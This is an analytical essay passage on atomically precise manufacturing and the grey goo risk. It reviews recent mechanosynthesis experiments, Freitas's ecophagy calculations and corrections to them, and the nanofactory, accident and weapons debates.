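In GiveWell's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014*, Moriarty said atomically precise manufacturing was probably feasible in principle for a fairly narrow set of materials. Nobody had yet built a three-dimensional object one atom at a time while controlling every atom's path. He thought, "speaking optimistically", that people might build very small objects this way in about 30 years, and that advanced manufacturing was extremely unlikely before then. One obstacle was the microscope tip, because experimenters needed to know and control the chemistry at its end.

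### Carbon on silicon

CBN Nano Technologies, the Ottawa company that worked around the tip problem, has links to the earlier effort. Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science* traces it to Nanofactory Corporation, which the Canadian Bank Note Company bought in 2017. Freitas and Merkle co-authored CBN Nano's main experimental papers.

A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp needle about a nanometre above a surface. A small current crosses the gap and changes so steeply with distance that experimenters can use it to detect single atoms. They can also push atoms around with the needle, but they rarely know exactly how the atoms at its tip are arranged. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues reversed this setup in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025). They scattered tall molecules of known structure over a silicon surface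 and replaced the needle with a silicon probe that ends in a flat, clean terrace. Each molecule stands on three legs and acts as both a microscope tip and a chemical tool. The terrace is the surface to be built on, and the experimenters move it from one molecule to the next.

Barrera and colleagues first used this method to remove single hydrogen atoms from the terrace. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, then used it to add carbon. Their tool molecule is a carbon cage with one germanium atom, which holds a pair of carbon atoms capped with iodine. They work at about 4 kelvin (−269 °C) in an extremely good vacuum, and each placement goes as follows:

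1. Voltage pulses remove two hydrogen atoms from the hydrogen-covered silicon, leaving two reactive sites on either side of a groove.
2. Away from the building site, a higher voltage knocks the iodine off a tool molecule and exposes the carbon.
3. With the voltage at zero, the experimenters bring the tool and the site together, going 0.05 nanometres closer at each attempt, until carbon bonds to silicon.
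4. They pull the two apart. The bond between germanium and carbon breaks, and the carbon pair swings down and bonds to the second site.
5. They move the site over a fresh tool molecule, which provides an image of the result.

The same procedure can add two carbon atoms to a pair already in place, making a chain of four. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the germanium tool on silicon without the hydrogen covering, and tested another tool with a carbon atom in place of the germanium.

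| Operation | Surface | Successes | Experimenters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | Hydrogen-covered silicon | 27 of 28 | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair | Bare silicon | 107 of 197 | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with the carbon-based tool | Bare silicon | 163 of 163 | Blue and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair | Prepared sites on hydrogen-covered silicon | 184 of 197 | Cowie and colleagues |
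| Place a second pair beside the first | Same | 71 of 73 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one of the two pairs to four atoms | Same | 45 of 49 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend the other pair to four atoms | Same | 27 of 32 | Cowie and colleagues |

These numbers are the best evidence so far on the sticky-fingers objection. The tool usually released its load when a germanium atom held it, but never when a carbon atom was in the same position. Each time, the tool with carbon pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. Stickiness is therefore a real problem, but chemists can sometimes solve it by changing one atom. Smalley's warning about wrong products also has some support. On bare silicon, the tool placed its load in little more than half of the attempts, and the carbon did not always settle in the same arrangement. Covering the surface with hydrogen, except at the two chosen sites,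 left the carbon far fewer places to attach.

The experiments also make the puzzling 2006 result from the diamond simulations more believable, although nobody has tested that reaction. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the germanium–carbon and silicon–carbon bonds have almost the same strength, 5.20 and 5.14 electronvolts, yet in the experiments the germanium bond nearly always broke first.

Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a sympathetic commentary, presents the work as a first experimental step toward answering whether mechanical control of reactions can be reliable outside water. Such control now appears to be reliable for a few reactions on silicon. The company has a commercial interest in this result, since it hopes to sell atomically precise manufacturing and has filed patents. Blue and colleagues state that their underlying data are not public.

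### How far this is from a machine that copies itself

The largest carbon pattern that Cowie and colleagues built has 18 atoms, arranged in an X, whereas Drexler's imagined replicator needed nearly 150 million. Errors also become more likely as the number of placements grows. If each placement succeeds 93 per cent of the time, a run of ten goes entirely right about half the time, and a run of 100 about once in a thousand attempts. A machine that could find and repair its mistakes would not need perfect placements, and Blue and colleagues made a start on this by picking up a stray silicon atom that an earlier step had left behind. They also removed about ten silicon atoms in sequence to form an L, working at 77 kelvin, a temperature that liquid nitrogen can provide.

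The patterns are also very simple. They are pairs and short chains of carbon attached to a flat surface, with no moving parts and without the solid network of bonds that a gear or an arm would need. Every step uses up a tool molecule that chemists made beforehand by ordinary synthesis, whereas a self-copying system would have to make or reload its own tools. The apparatus also includes a vacuum chamber, a cooling system and control electronics, none of which it could begin to build. The company has an early version of the first of the four requirements that the Nanofactory Collaboration listed, but on silicon instead of diamond. The collaboration had hoped for commercial nanofactories by 2030. Moriarty guessed that very small solid objects would take about 30 years, without allowing for help from AI. That guess now looks less optimistic than it did, but a nanofactory is still much further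 off.

Other groups use scanning probes to build electronics. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) describes wires and logic gates made by removing chosen hydrogen atoms from silicon. These devices may become useful long before anyone builds a molecular gear, but they process signals and cannot assemble anything.

DNA nanotechnology can produce structures in much larger quantities but is far behind in precision and materials. In DNA origami, researchers choose the sequences of DNA strands so that a long strand folds into a planned shape. They have made boxes, gears and rotors, and one small batch can contain about a trillion copies. A typical flat piece has around 200 points where a chemist can attach something, spread over 8,000 to 10,000 square nanometres, so neighbouring points are some six or seven nanometres apart,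 more than ten times the distance between atoms in a solid. Shvydun and colleagues also list limited size, stability and scale of production as problems researchers are still working on.

DNA machines can already copy themselves in a restricted sense. In 2023 Feng Zhou and colleagues reported in Science Robotics making a DNA robot about 100 nanometres across. It could grip other pieces of DNA, fold them into position, hold them while ultraviolet light joined them, and release the product, which could be a copy of the robot. The researchers supplied the pieces ready-made and drove each cycle by changing the temperature and the light. The robot cannot make those pieces from simpler chemicals or find energy for itself, so it is not an autonomous replicator.

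## How fast replicators could consume the biosphere

The grey goo argument requires replicators to outgrow living things and any human defence (premise N3). Within weeks of Joy's essay, Freitas (2000) tested this premise by calculation in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, assuming such machines could be built. He concluded that replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need some 20 months to consume the biosphere, and that people could detect every kind of outbreak he had examined early enough to respond. According to the website Edge, the paper soon reached the officials in charge of President Clinton's nanotechnology initiative.

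### Growth without limits

Freitas starts with the smallest replicator he thinks could work. It has two robot arms of four million atoms each, a simple computer and supporting parts, for a total of about 70 million atoms. Its mass is 1.7 × 10^-18 kilograms, less than a tenth of the mass of the replicator in Drexler's bottle. An arm that places a million atoms a second could place all 70 million in 70 seconds, so Freitas takes 100 seconds as a plausible minimum replication time. Arms that moved a hundred times faster might cut this to one second, but he thinks they would run too hot to be reliable.

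He put the carbon in all living things at 1.1 × 10^15 kilograms. Since life is about 23 per cent carbon by weight, the total living mass would be about 5 × 10^15 kilograms. Machines made mostly of carbon could reach a mass of about 1.2 × 10^15 kilograms before the carbon ran out.

To get there from a single machine, the population has to grow by a factor of about 7 × 10^32. Drexler's replicators doubled in each replication time T, because each copy started work only when it was complete. Freitas takes the fastest case, in which every part starts building as soon as it is finished. Growth then compounds continuously, and the starting mass multiplies by e^(t/T) after time t, where e is about 2.718. Reaching 7 × 10^32 takes 76 replication times, or a little over two hours. Machines that had to be complete before they started work would need 109 doublings, or about three hours.

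The size of the biosphere hardly affects this result, since halving it would shorten the time by only 69 seconds. With Drexler's replication time of 1,000 seconds, however, the 109 doublings would take 30 hours.

Freitas and Merkle later wrote that replicators can grow this way only if they do not break down or get destroyed too soon, and if they have plentiful materials and energy, somewhere to put their waste, and room to move. On a real planet they would run short of several of these.

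### Travel and scarce elements

Land carries about 10 kilograms of living matter per square metre. At Freitas's rate, the descendants of one machine would exhaust a square metre in about 70 minutes. After that, only the machines near the edge of the bare patch would have material to consume. The edge grows much more slowly than the area behind it, so the population would increase roughly with the square of the elapsed time, which is far slower than repeated doubling.

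Replicators can spread no faster than they can travel. Freitas assumes that they drift on the wind at about 10 metres a second. From a single release site, they would take more than three weeks to travel the 20,000 or so kilometres halfway round the world, and his table gives 30 days. With more release sites, the time falls in inverse proportion to the square root of their number, to six hours for 10,000 evenly spaced sites and 40 minutes for a million. Distance therefore gives some protection against a single laboratory leak but little against an attacker who scatters machines from aircraft.

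Kurzweil (2006) described how the machines could avoid the travel limit without aircraft. They would first spread quietly, using only one in a thousand trillion of the available carbon atoms, and later all start multiplying where they were. He thought they could then destroy the biosphere in about 90 minutes. By Freitas's estimate of the world's living carbon, the quiet stage would need only about a kilogram of it. Growing from that to the whole biosphere takes 50 doublings of 108 seconds each, so Kurzweil's figure matches Freitas's replication time, but it doesn't account for heat.

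A shortage of one element can also slow replication. Freitas compared the composition of three published designs for nanomachine parts with that of the human body and the Earth's crust. The parts are 3.7 to 8 per cent sulphur, compared with 0.2 per cent for the body and even less for the crust. A replicator with such parts would have to process 19 to 41 times as much material to get enough sulphur, and Freitas lengthens the replication time by the same factor. At worst, a replication time of 100 seconds becomes a little over an hour, and unlimited growth from one machine takes three to four days instead of two hours.

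Using the human body to represent all living matter overstates how much nitrogen and sulphur it contains. Most living matter is plants, and most of that is wood, which contains much less of both elements than people do. However, Freitas expected designers to avoid most scarce elements, and nobody has shown that a replicator would need sulphur at all.

### The heat limit

Building molecules wastes energy as heat. Drexler estimated that systems not specially designed to save energy would give off about 100 megajoules for each kilogram of finished product. A kilogram of replicators that copied itself every 100 seconds would then give off a megawatt of heat, as much as several hundred electric kettles. Long before they had consumed the biosphere, the replicators would be producing heat faster than the planet could easily lose it.

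The Earth loses heat by radiating it into space. Under the Stefan–Boltzmann law, the power that a warm body radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature:

radiated power = 4πR² × ε × σ × (temperature)^4

Here R is the Earth's radius and σ is a constant of nature, 5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The factor ε describes how well the surface radiates, and Freitas sets it at 0.97, the value for soot. The formula then reduces to 2.8 × 10^7 × (temperature)^4 watts, and the rest of the calculation takes four steps:

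1. Sunlight delivers 1.75 × 10^17 watts, which by itself would keep this simplified Earth at 281 kelvin (8°C).
2. At 285 kelvin, four degrees warmer, the planet radiates about 1.85 × 10^17 watts. The replicators can supply the difference, about 10^16 watts.
3. Converting 5 × 10^15 kilograms of living matter at 100 megajoules per kilogram releases 5 × 10^23 joules.
4. Dividing the heat by the permitted power gives 5 × 10^7 seconds, or 19 months, which Freitas rounds to 20.

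For comparison, 10^16 watts is more than 800 times the rate at which humanity used energy in 1998, according to *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999).

The famous figure of 19 months is correct for converting the whole biosphere, but Freitas's table labels it as the duration of the last doubling, in which the machines convert the remaining half. His calculation uses the heat from the whole biosphere. The last doubling would release half as much heat and take nine and a half months. Once heat limits growth, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so all the doublings together take twice as long as the last, or 19 months. In another example, with the planet at 300 kelvin, Freitas doubles a number that already covers the whole biosphere and gets seven months, where his formula gives less than four.

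Four degrees is not a physical barrier. Freitas chose it as roughly the warming that climate scientists would notice at once. Replicators that did not need to hide could run much hotter, until water boiled at 373 kelvin or wood caught fire at about 500. The times also shrink in direct proportion to the energy wasted. These are Freitas's figures, converted from seconds:

| Average temperature of the planet | 0.1 MJ per kg | 10 MJ per kg | 100 MJ per kg |
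|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (12°C) | 14 hours | 8 weeks | 19 months |
| 300 K (27°C) | 3 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| 373 K (100°C) | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 12 days |

The left-hand column uses Drexler's theoretical figure for machines that waste hardly any energy because every step is almost reversible. Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this. Even with such machines, Kurzweil's 90 minutes would be too short. The last doubling would take less than two minutes, and by Freitas's numbers it would heat the planet to about 270°C and set the remaining forests on fire.

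Replicators could also escape notice by working slowly, but they would still have to consume living matter faster than it regrows. Freitas estimated that this would mean removing between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the world's living matter each year. By his heat balance, even the upper rate would warm the planet by only about 0.6°C, so people would have to find such an outbreak by looking for forest loss or for the machines themselves.

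### Where the heat would come from

The third step uses 5 × 10^23 joules, which is more energy than the biosphere contains. The heat balance already counts all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so any extra heat has to come from burning living matter. Freitas calculates elsewhere in the paper that burning the entire biosphere would release about 10^23 joules, a fifth of the amount used to calculate the 20 months. The figures differ because Drexler's 100 megajoules are for each kilogram of finished machine, while Freitas applies them to each kilogram of raw material, less than a quarter of which could end up in machines.

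The biosphere also contains about half as much carbon as Freitas thought. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, combined hundreds of studies and estimated the total at 550 billion tonnes, uncertain by a factor of 1.7. The Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Distribution of biomass on the planet* uses this as its reference estimate. The dry mass of living matter is about twice the mass of its carbon, or 1.1 × 10^15 kilograms. If it burns like wood, at 19 megajoules per kilogram, it can release about 2.1 × 10^22 joules.

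| Assumption about the heat | Total heat | Time with 4°C of warming |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MJ for every kg of living matter, as in Freitas | 5 × 10^23 J | 19 months |
| The same, with the biomass estimate of Bar-On and colleagues | 2.4 × 10^23 J | 9 months |
| 100 MJ for every kg of carbon built into machines | 5.5 × 10^22 J | 9 weeks |
| All the energy in living matter, burnt as wood | 2.1 × 10^22 J | 24 days |

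The last row is an upper limit on the heat that machines of any design could release. Wasteful replicators would run out of fuel sooner and turn less of the biosphere into copies, without exceeding that limit. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, only about a quarter of the carbon could become machinery, and the rest would go into the air as carbon dioxide. Freitas noted that conversion might stop short for this reason, but that the burnt carbon would still be lost to life.

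Another correction lengthens the estimate. The formula spreads the heat evenly over the globe, but Bar-On and colleagues found nearly 80 times as much living matter on land as in the sea, and land covers only 29 per cent of the surface. If the heat stayed over land, the time would rise from 24 days to about 12 weeks. The heat limit would still slow the replicators, but at Freitas's own detection threshold they would consume the biosphere in weeks or a few months rather than 20 months.

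Real machines might use far more than 100 megajoules per kilogram to copy themselves. Freitas and Merkle calculated that an assembler they designed would use between 3,800 and 15,000 megajoules per kilogram, compared with 48 for the bacterium *E. coli*. The bacterium consumes about three times its own weight in glucose to make a new cell. Their assembler was not meant to forage, but a foraging machine that inefficient would have to burn 200 to 800 times its own weight in dry wood for each copy, which it could hardly do in 100 seconds.

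### Finney's objections and Bradbury's reply

A month after the paper appeared, the cryptographer Hal Finney criticised it in a mailing-list post, *Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney, 2000). He praised the numbers but not the conclusion. He thought the 20-month scenario absurd because it supposes that replicators would eat the whole biosphere while keeping the temperature below a threshold. He argued that people would notice the destruction itself, such as the loss of New York, without having to check the average global temperature.

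Finney also objected to the figure of 100 megajoules. Drexler had given it for systems in which saving energy was not a priority, but it would be a priority for machines designed to avoid detection by their heat. Plants already use only 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon. At 10 megajoules, Finney calculated, Freitas's seven months would shrink to about three weeks. (Without the accidental doubling, it would be 12 days.) Finally, he complained that Freitas treated detection as the hard part and defence as almost automatic, by proposing defenders that could inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth while assuming attackers less efficient than a leaf.

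Robert Bradbury, who had argued over drafts of the paper and prepared the web version, answered the next day. Bradbury (2000), in *Re*, agreed that the 20-month scenario made little sense as a story and said that the paper was meant to set limits. He defended the energy figure more firmly. He reasoned that biology has had billions of years to become efficient, so early nanotechnology would do worse, and that a machine can save energy only by working more slowly. He knew of no evidence that a machine could be both fast and efficient.

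That trade-off is physically sound, and it makes the 17-minute entry in Freitas's table very doubtful. Merkle conjectured that some molecular processes might waste almost no energy, but *Nanomedicine, Volume I* also reports his observation that essentially all current proposals were quite dissipative. The trade-off is a weaker objection to Finney's figure of 10 megajoules, which is a hundred times the near-reversible figure and assumes only a few times the efficiency of a plant. The energy available in living matter shortens the 20 months at any efficiency.

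Freitas and Bradbury differed less about defence than they seemed to. Bradbury assumed that attackers and defenders had comparable technology. He wrote that if defenders had prepared, it would make little difference whether they had seven months or 20, but he thought 20 months would not save defenders who had not taken the threat seriously. His first reaction to the draft had been that 20 months was much too fast and everyone was doomed. Freitas calculated how long an outbreak might last, but the claim that this is long enough depends on a defence that does not exist.

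### Grey dust

Freitas considered solar-powered replicators that float in the air and build themselves from its gases, taking carbon from carbon dioxide and hydrogen from water vapour. Their heat would not reveal them, because they would add none to the planet's heat budget. They would kill by blocking the light that plants need, a scenario he called "grey dust".

Such machines would have to consist almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, because the air holds only traces of anything else. Freitas examined three machine parts. One is 91 per cent those four elements by weight, and the other two are more than half silicon. He thought a four-element replicator would be very difficult to build but possible in theory.

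Smaller machines would copy themselves faster, because they have more surface relative to their mass for collecting gas and light. But they would need shielding from ultraviolet light, which breaks chemical bonds, and this limits how small they could be. Freitas gives each machine a graphite shield about 215 nanometres thick around a core 59 nanometres in radius, for a total radius of about 275 nanometres. He puts its replication time at 2,750 seconds, or about 46 minutes.

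He defines full opacity as the point at which the machines' combined cross-section equals the surface area of the Earth. This takes about 4 × 10^11 kilograms of machines, which contain less than 0.05 per cent of the carbon in the air. Starting from one machine, continuous growth reaches 1 per cent of that population in 1.85 days and all of it in 2.0 days. Instruments of the time could detect a 1 per cent dimming of the Sun, so they would give three and a half hours' warning. At full opacity, some sunlight would still pass between the randomly scattered machines, but if production continued at the same rate, they would block more than 99 per cent of it three hours later. Growth would by then be steady instead of exponential, because the machines would be competing for light.

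This is hard to reconcile with Freitas's statement that "all ecophagic scenarios examined appear to permit early detection". He suggests that better dust monitors might detect the machines at less than a hundred-millionth of full opacity. That would lengthen the warning to about 14 hours, if the monitors could distinguish a few replicators from the millions of ordinary particles in each cubic metre of air. As a defence, he proposes that swarms of other machines carry a very fine net through the whole atmosphere, but a single sweep would take about 24 hours.

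Finney (2000), in *Re*, called grey dust "an amazingly virulent threat". He thought the net was unpromising as a defence, because the defenders would have to start again if they missed any machines. He doubted that four elements were enough to build the machines, and hoped they were not.

The two-day estimate is also too short by Freitas's own equations. It leaves out travel time, and a cloud drifting at wind speed from one site would take about a month to cover the globe. It also assumes more power than sunlight provides. His formula for solar-powered machines gives a replication time for a 275-nanometre replicator of 3,700 seconds in strong sun and 14,700 seconds at 100 watts per square metre, which is closer to the average over day and night. At the slower rate, full opacity takes 11 days and the warning lasts about 19 hours. The claim about early detection is still weakest for grey dust.

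### Replicators on rock and on the seabed

In two further cases, the machines multiply using nonliving material and then destroy life. "Grey lichen" would use silicon, aluminium, iron and other common elements in rock, powered by sunlight. If it covered all the world's land and worked at 30 per cent efficiency, it could build about 60,000 tonnes of machinery a second and match the mass of the biosphere in 2.6 years. By then it would have converted the top centimetre of the continents. Plants would be in trouble much earlier, because a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick could shade the ground with less than a ten-thousandth of that mass. Freitas relies on regular sampling of soil and rock to detect grey lichen, rather than on its heat, which would come from sunlight that the ground absorbs anyway.

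In Freitas's "grey plankton" scenario, replicators would grow on the seabed, where frozen methane holds about ten times as much carbon as he estimates for the biosphere, and then spread to land. Getting enough energy would be difficult, because combining methane with dissolved carbon dioxide yields only half a megajoule per kilogram of carbon, 1/200 of what he assumes the machines need. He suggests that they might bring oxygen down from the surface in tiny pressurised tanks.

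Freitas also argues that thermometers would reveal grey plankton when its total mass was only 20,000 tonnes, because its heat would make the water at the seabed 1°C warmer than the water 100 metres above. This assumes that heat moves through the sea only by conduction. He elsewhere puts the natural heat flow from the Earth's interior at 0.05 watts per square metre, ten times what these replicators would add. On that assumption, the natural flow should already make the water at the seabed 10°C warmer than the water 100 metres above. It does not, because sea water mixes, so the replicators' heat would be much harder to detect than he supposed.

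### What astronomers might see

Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley-James (2015), in *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations*, asked whether telescopes could find planets whose inhabitants had destroyed themselves, and included grey goo among the causes. They cited Freitas's estimate that about a quarter of Earth's biomass could become replicators, perhaps within a few weeks. The remains would be artificial sand with grains of nearly uniform size, some suspended in the air and some piled into dunes.

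A dusty atmosphere would be weak evidence of replicators, since an asteroid impact or a nuclear war could also produce one. Dunes of replicators might be more distinctive. Loose grains cast small shadows on one another, and these shadows are hidden when the light comes from directly behind the observer. The Moon brightens by about 40 per cent for this reason as it approaches full. A planet covered in replicators might brighten similarly just before it passed behind its star, although natural dust like the Moon's has the same effect.

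Stevens and colleagues estimated that wind and rivers would carry no more than a few billion tonnes of the sand into the sea each year, and that the signs would therefore last for several thousand years. That looks too long, because a quarter of Freitas's biosphere is about 1.2 trillion tonnes, which would disappear in 400 years at three billion tonnes a year and in 1,200 years at one billion.

### The assumptions behind the numbers

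Replication time has a limited effect on how long the land-based case would take. In Freitas's example at 300 kelvin, heat becomes the limit on growth when the machines reach only 0.001 per cent of the mass of the biosphere, and the remaining seventeen doublings take nearly all the time. A machine that needed an hour for each copy would reach that point days later than one that needed 100 seconds, but the rest of the process would take almost the same time for both. For grey dust, replication time determines both how fast the machines multiply and how much warning there would be. Nobody has measured it for any machine of this kind.

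Freitas also assumes that one small machine can digest everything from wood to bone. His count of 70 million atoms is a minimum for a machine that can build, and he does not list the equipment it would need to break down thousands of different natural substances. Even the fastest bacteria need certain foods and suitable conditions. A more versatile machine would probably be larger and slower, but nobody can calculate by how much because no design exists.

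He acknowledged that the heat calculation was crude and left the mixing of hot air, its effects on the weather and the uneven distribution of plants to later research. Stevens and colleagues used his estimates without redoing the physics. A climate model could test the heat calculation today without anyone building a replicator.

Finally, Freitas's growth formula leaves out machine failure, although a population shrinks if its members fail faster than they copy themselves. Freitas calculated how long the airborne machines could survive ultraviolet light. He made no similar estimate for machines working in leaf litter, sea water or an animal's gut, so nobody knows whether one would last long enough there to finish a copy.

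## Whether runaway replicators would come from accident or intent

Replicators able to outgrow the biosphere could do harm only if somebody built and released them (premise N4). In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler warned that humanity could not risk certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers. By 2004 he had concluded that nobody needed to build such machines, and that the greater danger was what people might choose to do with nanotechnology.

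### How a factory can double its capacity

Drexler set out this position in *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), a short paper with Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a think tank. They argued that nanotechnology did not need the small self-copying machines of early proposals, because a factory could grow as a whole.

Each device in such a factory does one job, such as holding a part or making one kind of bond. No device can build a copy of itself, but Freitas and Merkle explain that together they can make every kind of device the factory contains. The owners use the first factory to build a second, then run both. In *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, Phoenix (2003) worked through the power supply, assembly steps and radiation damage for one design and concluded that the factory should be able to duplicate itself.

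In GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), Phoenix estimated that a factory able to copy itself in a day could lead to a billion factories in a month. That is 30 doublings, the same exponential growth as in Drexler's bottle, but these factories depend on people for feedstock. If each factory weighed ten kilograms, a billion would weigh ten million tonnes. Their owners would have to supply at least that much feedstock, and growth would stop wherever they stopped supplying it.

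### What a factory lacks

Phoenix's think tank listed five capabilities that grey goo would have to combine in one small package. Freitas (2006) reprints the list in *Molecular Manufacturing*, and the table compares these capabilities with those of a nanofactory.

| Capability | Autonomous replicator | Nanofactory |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | Travels through its surroundings | Stays where its owners put it |
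| Shell | Thin barrier against stray chemicals and ultraviolet light | Bulky casing in a controlled place |
| Control | Full blueprints, and a computer to read them, in every machine | Can take its instructions from outside |
| Metabolism | Breaks down whatever it finds into simple feedstock | None, because owners deliver the feedstock |
| Fabrication | Turns feedstock into a complete copy | Yes, but divided among many devices |

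A machine in the wild would also have to find its own energy, which a factory gets from a cable.

People could lose control of a factory in several ways without creating a replicator. The Foresight Institute wrote in 2004 that a device that fell out would be "as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket". If a software fault kept the factory making copies of itself, it would stop when the feedstock ran out. Theft is more serious, because a thief could make anything they had a design for. That might include an autonomous replicator, but only if somebody had already designed one.

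### What Drexler regretted

In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) explained that he had described a worst case in 1986 because he feared the public would be too charmed by nanotechnology's benefits to consider its risks. He had not expected swarms of "nanobugs" to dominate the subject, or scientists to start denying the original ideas to distance their own work from them.

Nanowerk's *Gray Goo* reports that Drexler wished he had never used the term. In his own article, Drexler wrote that he still thought it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits without the risks, but that he would have chosen a duller name, such as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". He would also have started describing factories sooner, so that people pictured a bulky machine with a fan and rubber feet.

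Drexler still held that physical law does not forbid runaway replication, but he called the scenario an "obsolete distraction" because factories would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody would have an incentive to do the difficult engineering. This is a good reason to expect that manufacturers will not build replicators, but it is weaker when applied to people who might want the destruction itself.

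### Whether the missing functions could arise by accident

In his 2000 paper, Freitas judged that machines able to consume the biosphere were "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident". He thought building them would take a long, purposeful effort, except in experiments meant to create general-purpose artificial life. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology went further and said that molecular manufacturing posed "absolutely no risk" of accidental grey goo at any point.

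Joy suggested in Wired (2000) that grey goo could come from a simple laboratory accident. He compared it to ice-nine, a form of ice that freezes the oceans in a Kurt Vonnegut novel. But ice-nine is only a crystal, which can spread without any machinery. Joy also cited a real peptide, a chain of 32 amino acids, that helps make copies of itself. It joins ready-made fragments that chemists supply, and it has no metabolism or any way to find more fragments.

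Copying errors are a more plausible route, because living things evolved through them. Suppose a factory needed five particular changes to its blueprint before it could digest wood, each occurring once in a million copies and none useful without the others. All five would occur together once in 10^30 copies, and even a billion factories would fall far short of that number. Evolution can overcome such odds if each change is useful by itself, because selection preserves the changes one at a time. But a slight ability to break down wood is useless to a factory that runs on purified feedstock, so selection would not preserve it.

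Errors matter more in a machine that carries its own blueprint and passes it on. The Foresight Institute recommends encoding the blueprint so that any copying error scrambles the decoded version. A mutant would then have no usable blueprint to pass on, so the machines could not evolve. This works only if designers include the code, and it would not stop someone who knew the code from rewriting the blueprint.

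The case for "absolutely no risk" is weakest for machines somewhere between a factory and an autonomous replicator. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, suggests that replicators dependent on people might be useful in medicine, environmental monitoring and security. Some of these would have to move about and survive outdoors. If one could also digest natural materials and copy itself, and needed people only to supply one artificial ingredient, a single change that let it use a natural substitute might make it autonomous. On the assumptions above, that would happen once in a million copies instead of once in 10^30. The likelihood of an accident therefore depends mostly on how many of the five capabilities people have already built into one machine.

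Freitas's exception concerns experiments that search for designs by trial and error. A genetic algorithm generates many variants of a design, scores them, alters and combines the best, and repeats the process. If researchers built the variants as real machines and favoured those that survived outdoors, they would be selecting for the functions a factory lacks. The machines might also develop abilities nobody had planned. If they escaped, it would be an accident made possible by deliberate work. Freitas's proposed moratorium would have covered such experiments.

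### Why weapons rank above grey goo

Open Philanthropy also concluded that someone would have to design grey goo deliberately. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology saw essentially no military or commercial value in it and only limited value for terrorists. But it thought blackmailers could threaten a release that would be very expensive to clean up, and irresponsible hobbyists might release it for the challenge, as some people do with computer viruses. Phoenix told GiveWell that someone would probably try to make grey goo eventually. If he is right, the main protection is how hard it is to engineer, rather than a lack of motive.

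Phoenix still did not consider it the main threat. In The Kurzweil Library's *Worse Than Gray Goo* (2004), he says humanity is "probably doomed" if amateurs can ever release dangerous goo, but he expects much more severe dangers to come first. He argues that other weapons made with nanotechnology would destroy faster and be easier to control, so governments would find them easier to justify using. Joy had made a related point in Wired, writing that an attacker need not be suicidal because a nanotechnological weapon could affect only a certain region or a genetically distinct group of people. Such weapons could be a danger even if premise N2, that machines can copy themselves from natural materials, is false.

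Phoenix's greatest concern was how quickly factories could produce new kinds of weapons. If the factories doubled daily and feedstock kept up, a country with a ten-day lead would have about a thousand times its rival's capacity. Governments that saw this coming might attack before a rival's factories were ready, or demand intrusive surveillance of its laboratories. Nuclear deterrence relies on each side knowing what the other could do in return, and Phoenix doubted that anyone could work this out while new attacks and defences kept appearing. The list of dangers in Treder and Phoenix's *Small Machines, Big Choices* begins with a fast arms race that leads to global war.

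This is a reasonable ranking by likelihood, because the weapons require less new technology than grey goo. But grey goo could be much less likely and still contribute as much to existential risk, because a war might leave survivors who could rebuild, while few people, if any, would survive the loss of the biosphere. Phoenix also hoped that the weapons might never appear, since people have not pursued many of the dangerous uses of biotechnology.

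He told GiveWell that a secret government programme might develop the technology in as little as ten years without any warning. He had come to prefer gradual, public development by hobbyists and academics, which would be less likely to give one country a decisive lead. But this would also give the tools to hobbyists, one of the groups his think tank had named as a possible source of grey goo.

### Whether defenders would have the advantage

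Freitas assumed that defenders would have technology as good as the attackers'. He expected a malicious attack to have two stages, in which the machines would first multiply, as quietly as possible, and then start to destroy. While they were multiplying, he gave defenders three advantages:

- Defenders can build their own machines in advance and put them in position.
- The defending machines only have to attack, while the replicators also have to copy themselves and either hide or fight back.
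- Disabling a complex machine usually takes less time, energy and material than building one.

He expressed the balance as a formula. Defenders can keep the number of replicators from growing if

mass of defenders ≥ (time to find and disable one replicator ÷ replication time) × mass of replicators

If replication takes 100 seconds, and finding and disabling a replicator takes ten, the defenders need only a tenth of the replicators' mass. But finding them could take much longer, especially early in an outbreak, when they are rare. Once the replicators turn to destruction, only the first advantage remains fully effective.

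Early detection would therefore require a lot of surveillance. Freitas calculated that checking every cell on Earth except bacteria about once a year, at 100 seconds per cell, would take 10^21 microscopic machines. Together they would occupy only about 1,000 cubic metres, less than half the volume of an Olympic swimming pool, and use about 10 gigawatts of power.

Phoenix, by contrast, thought that nanofactories would help attackers much more than defenders. The two views are compatible because they concern different threats. The early advantages Freitas described depend on catching an enemy that is still multiplying in the open. An arsenal would be built inside factories on its owner's territory and could reach full size before anyone used it, so those advantages would not help much against the weapons Phoenix feared most.

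Drexler proposed in 1986 that people defend against runaway replicators by building a kind of immune system for the biosphere. Joy objected in Wired in 2000 that nothing could stop such a system from developing autoimmune problems. Later that year, responding to Freitas, he called a shield of this kind "outlandishly dangerous".

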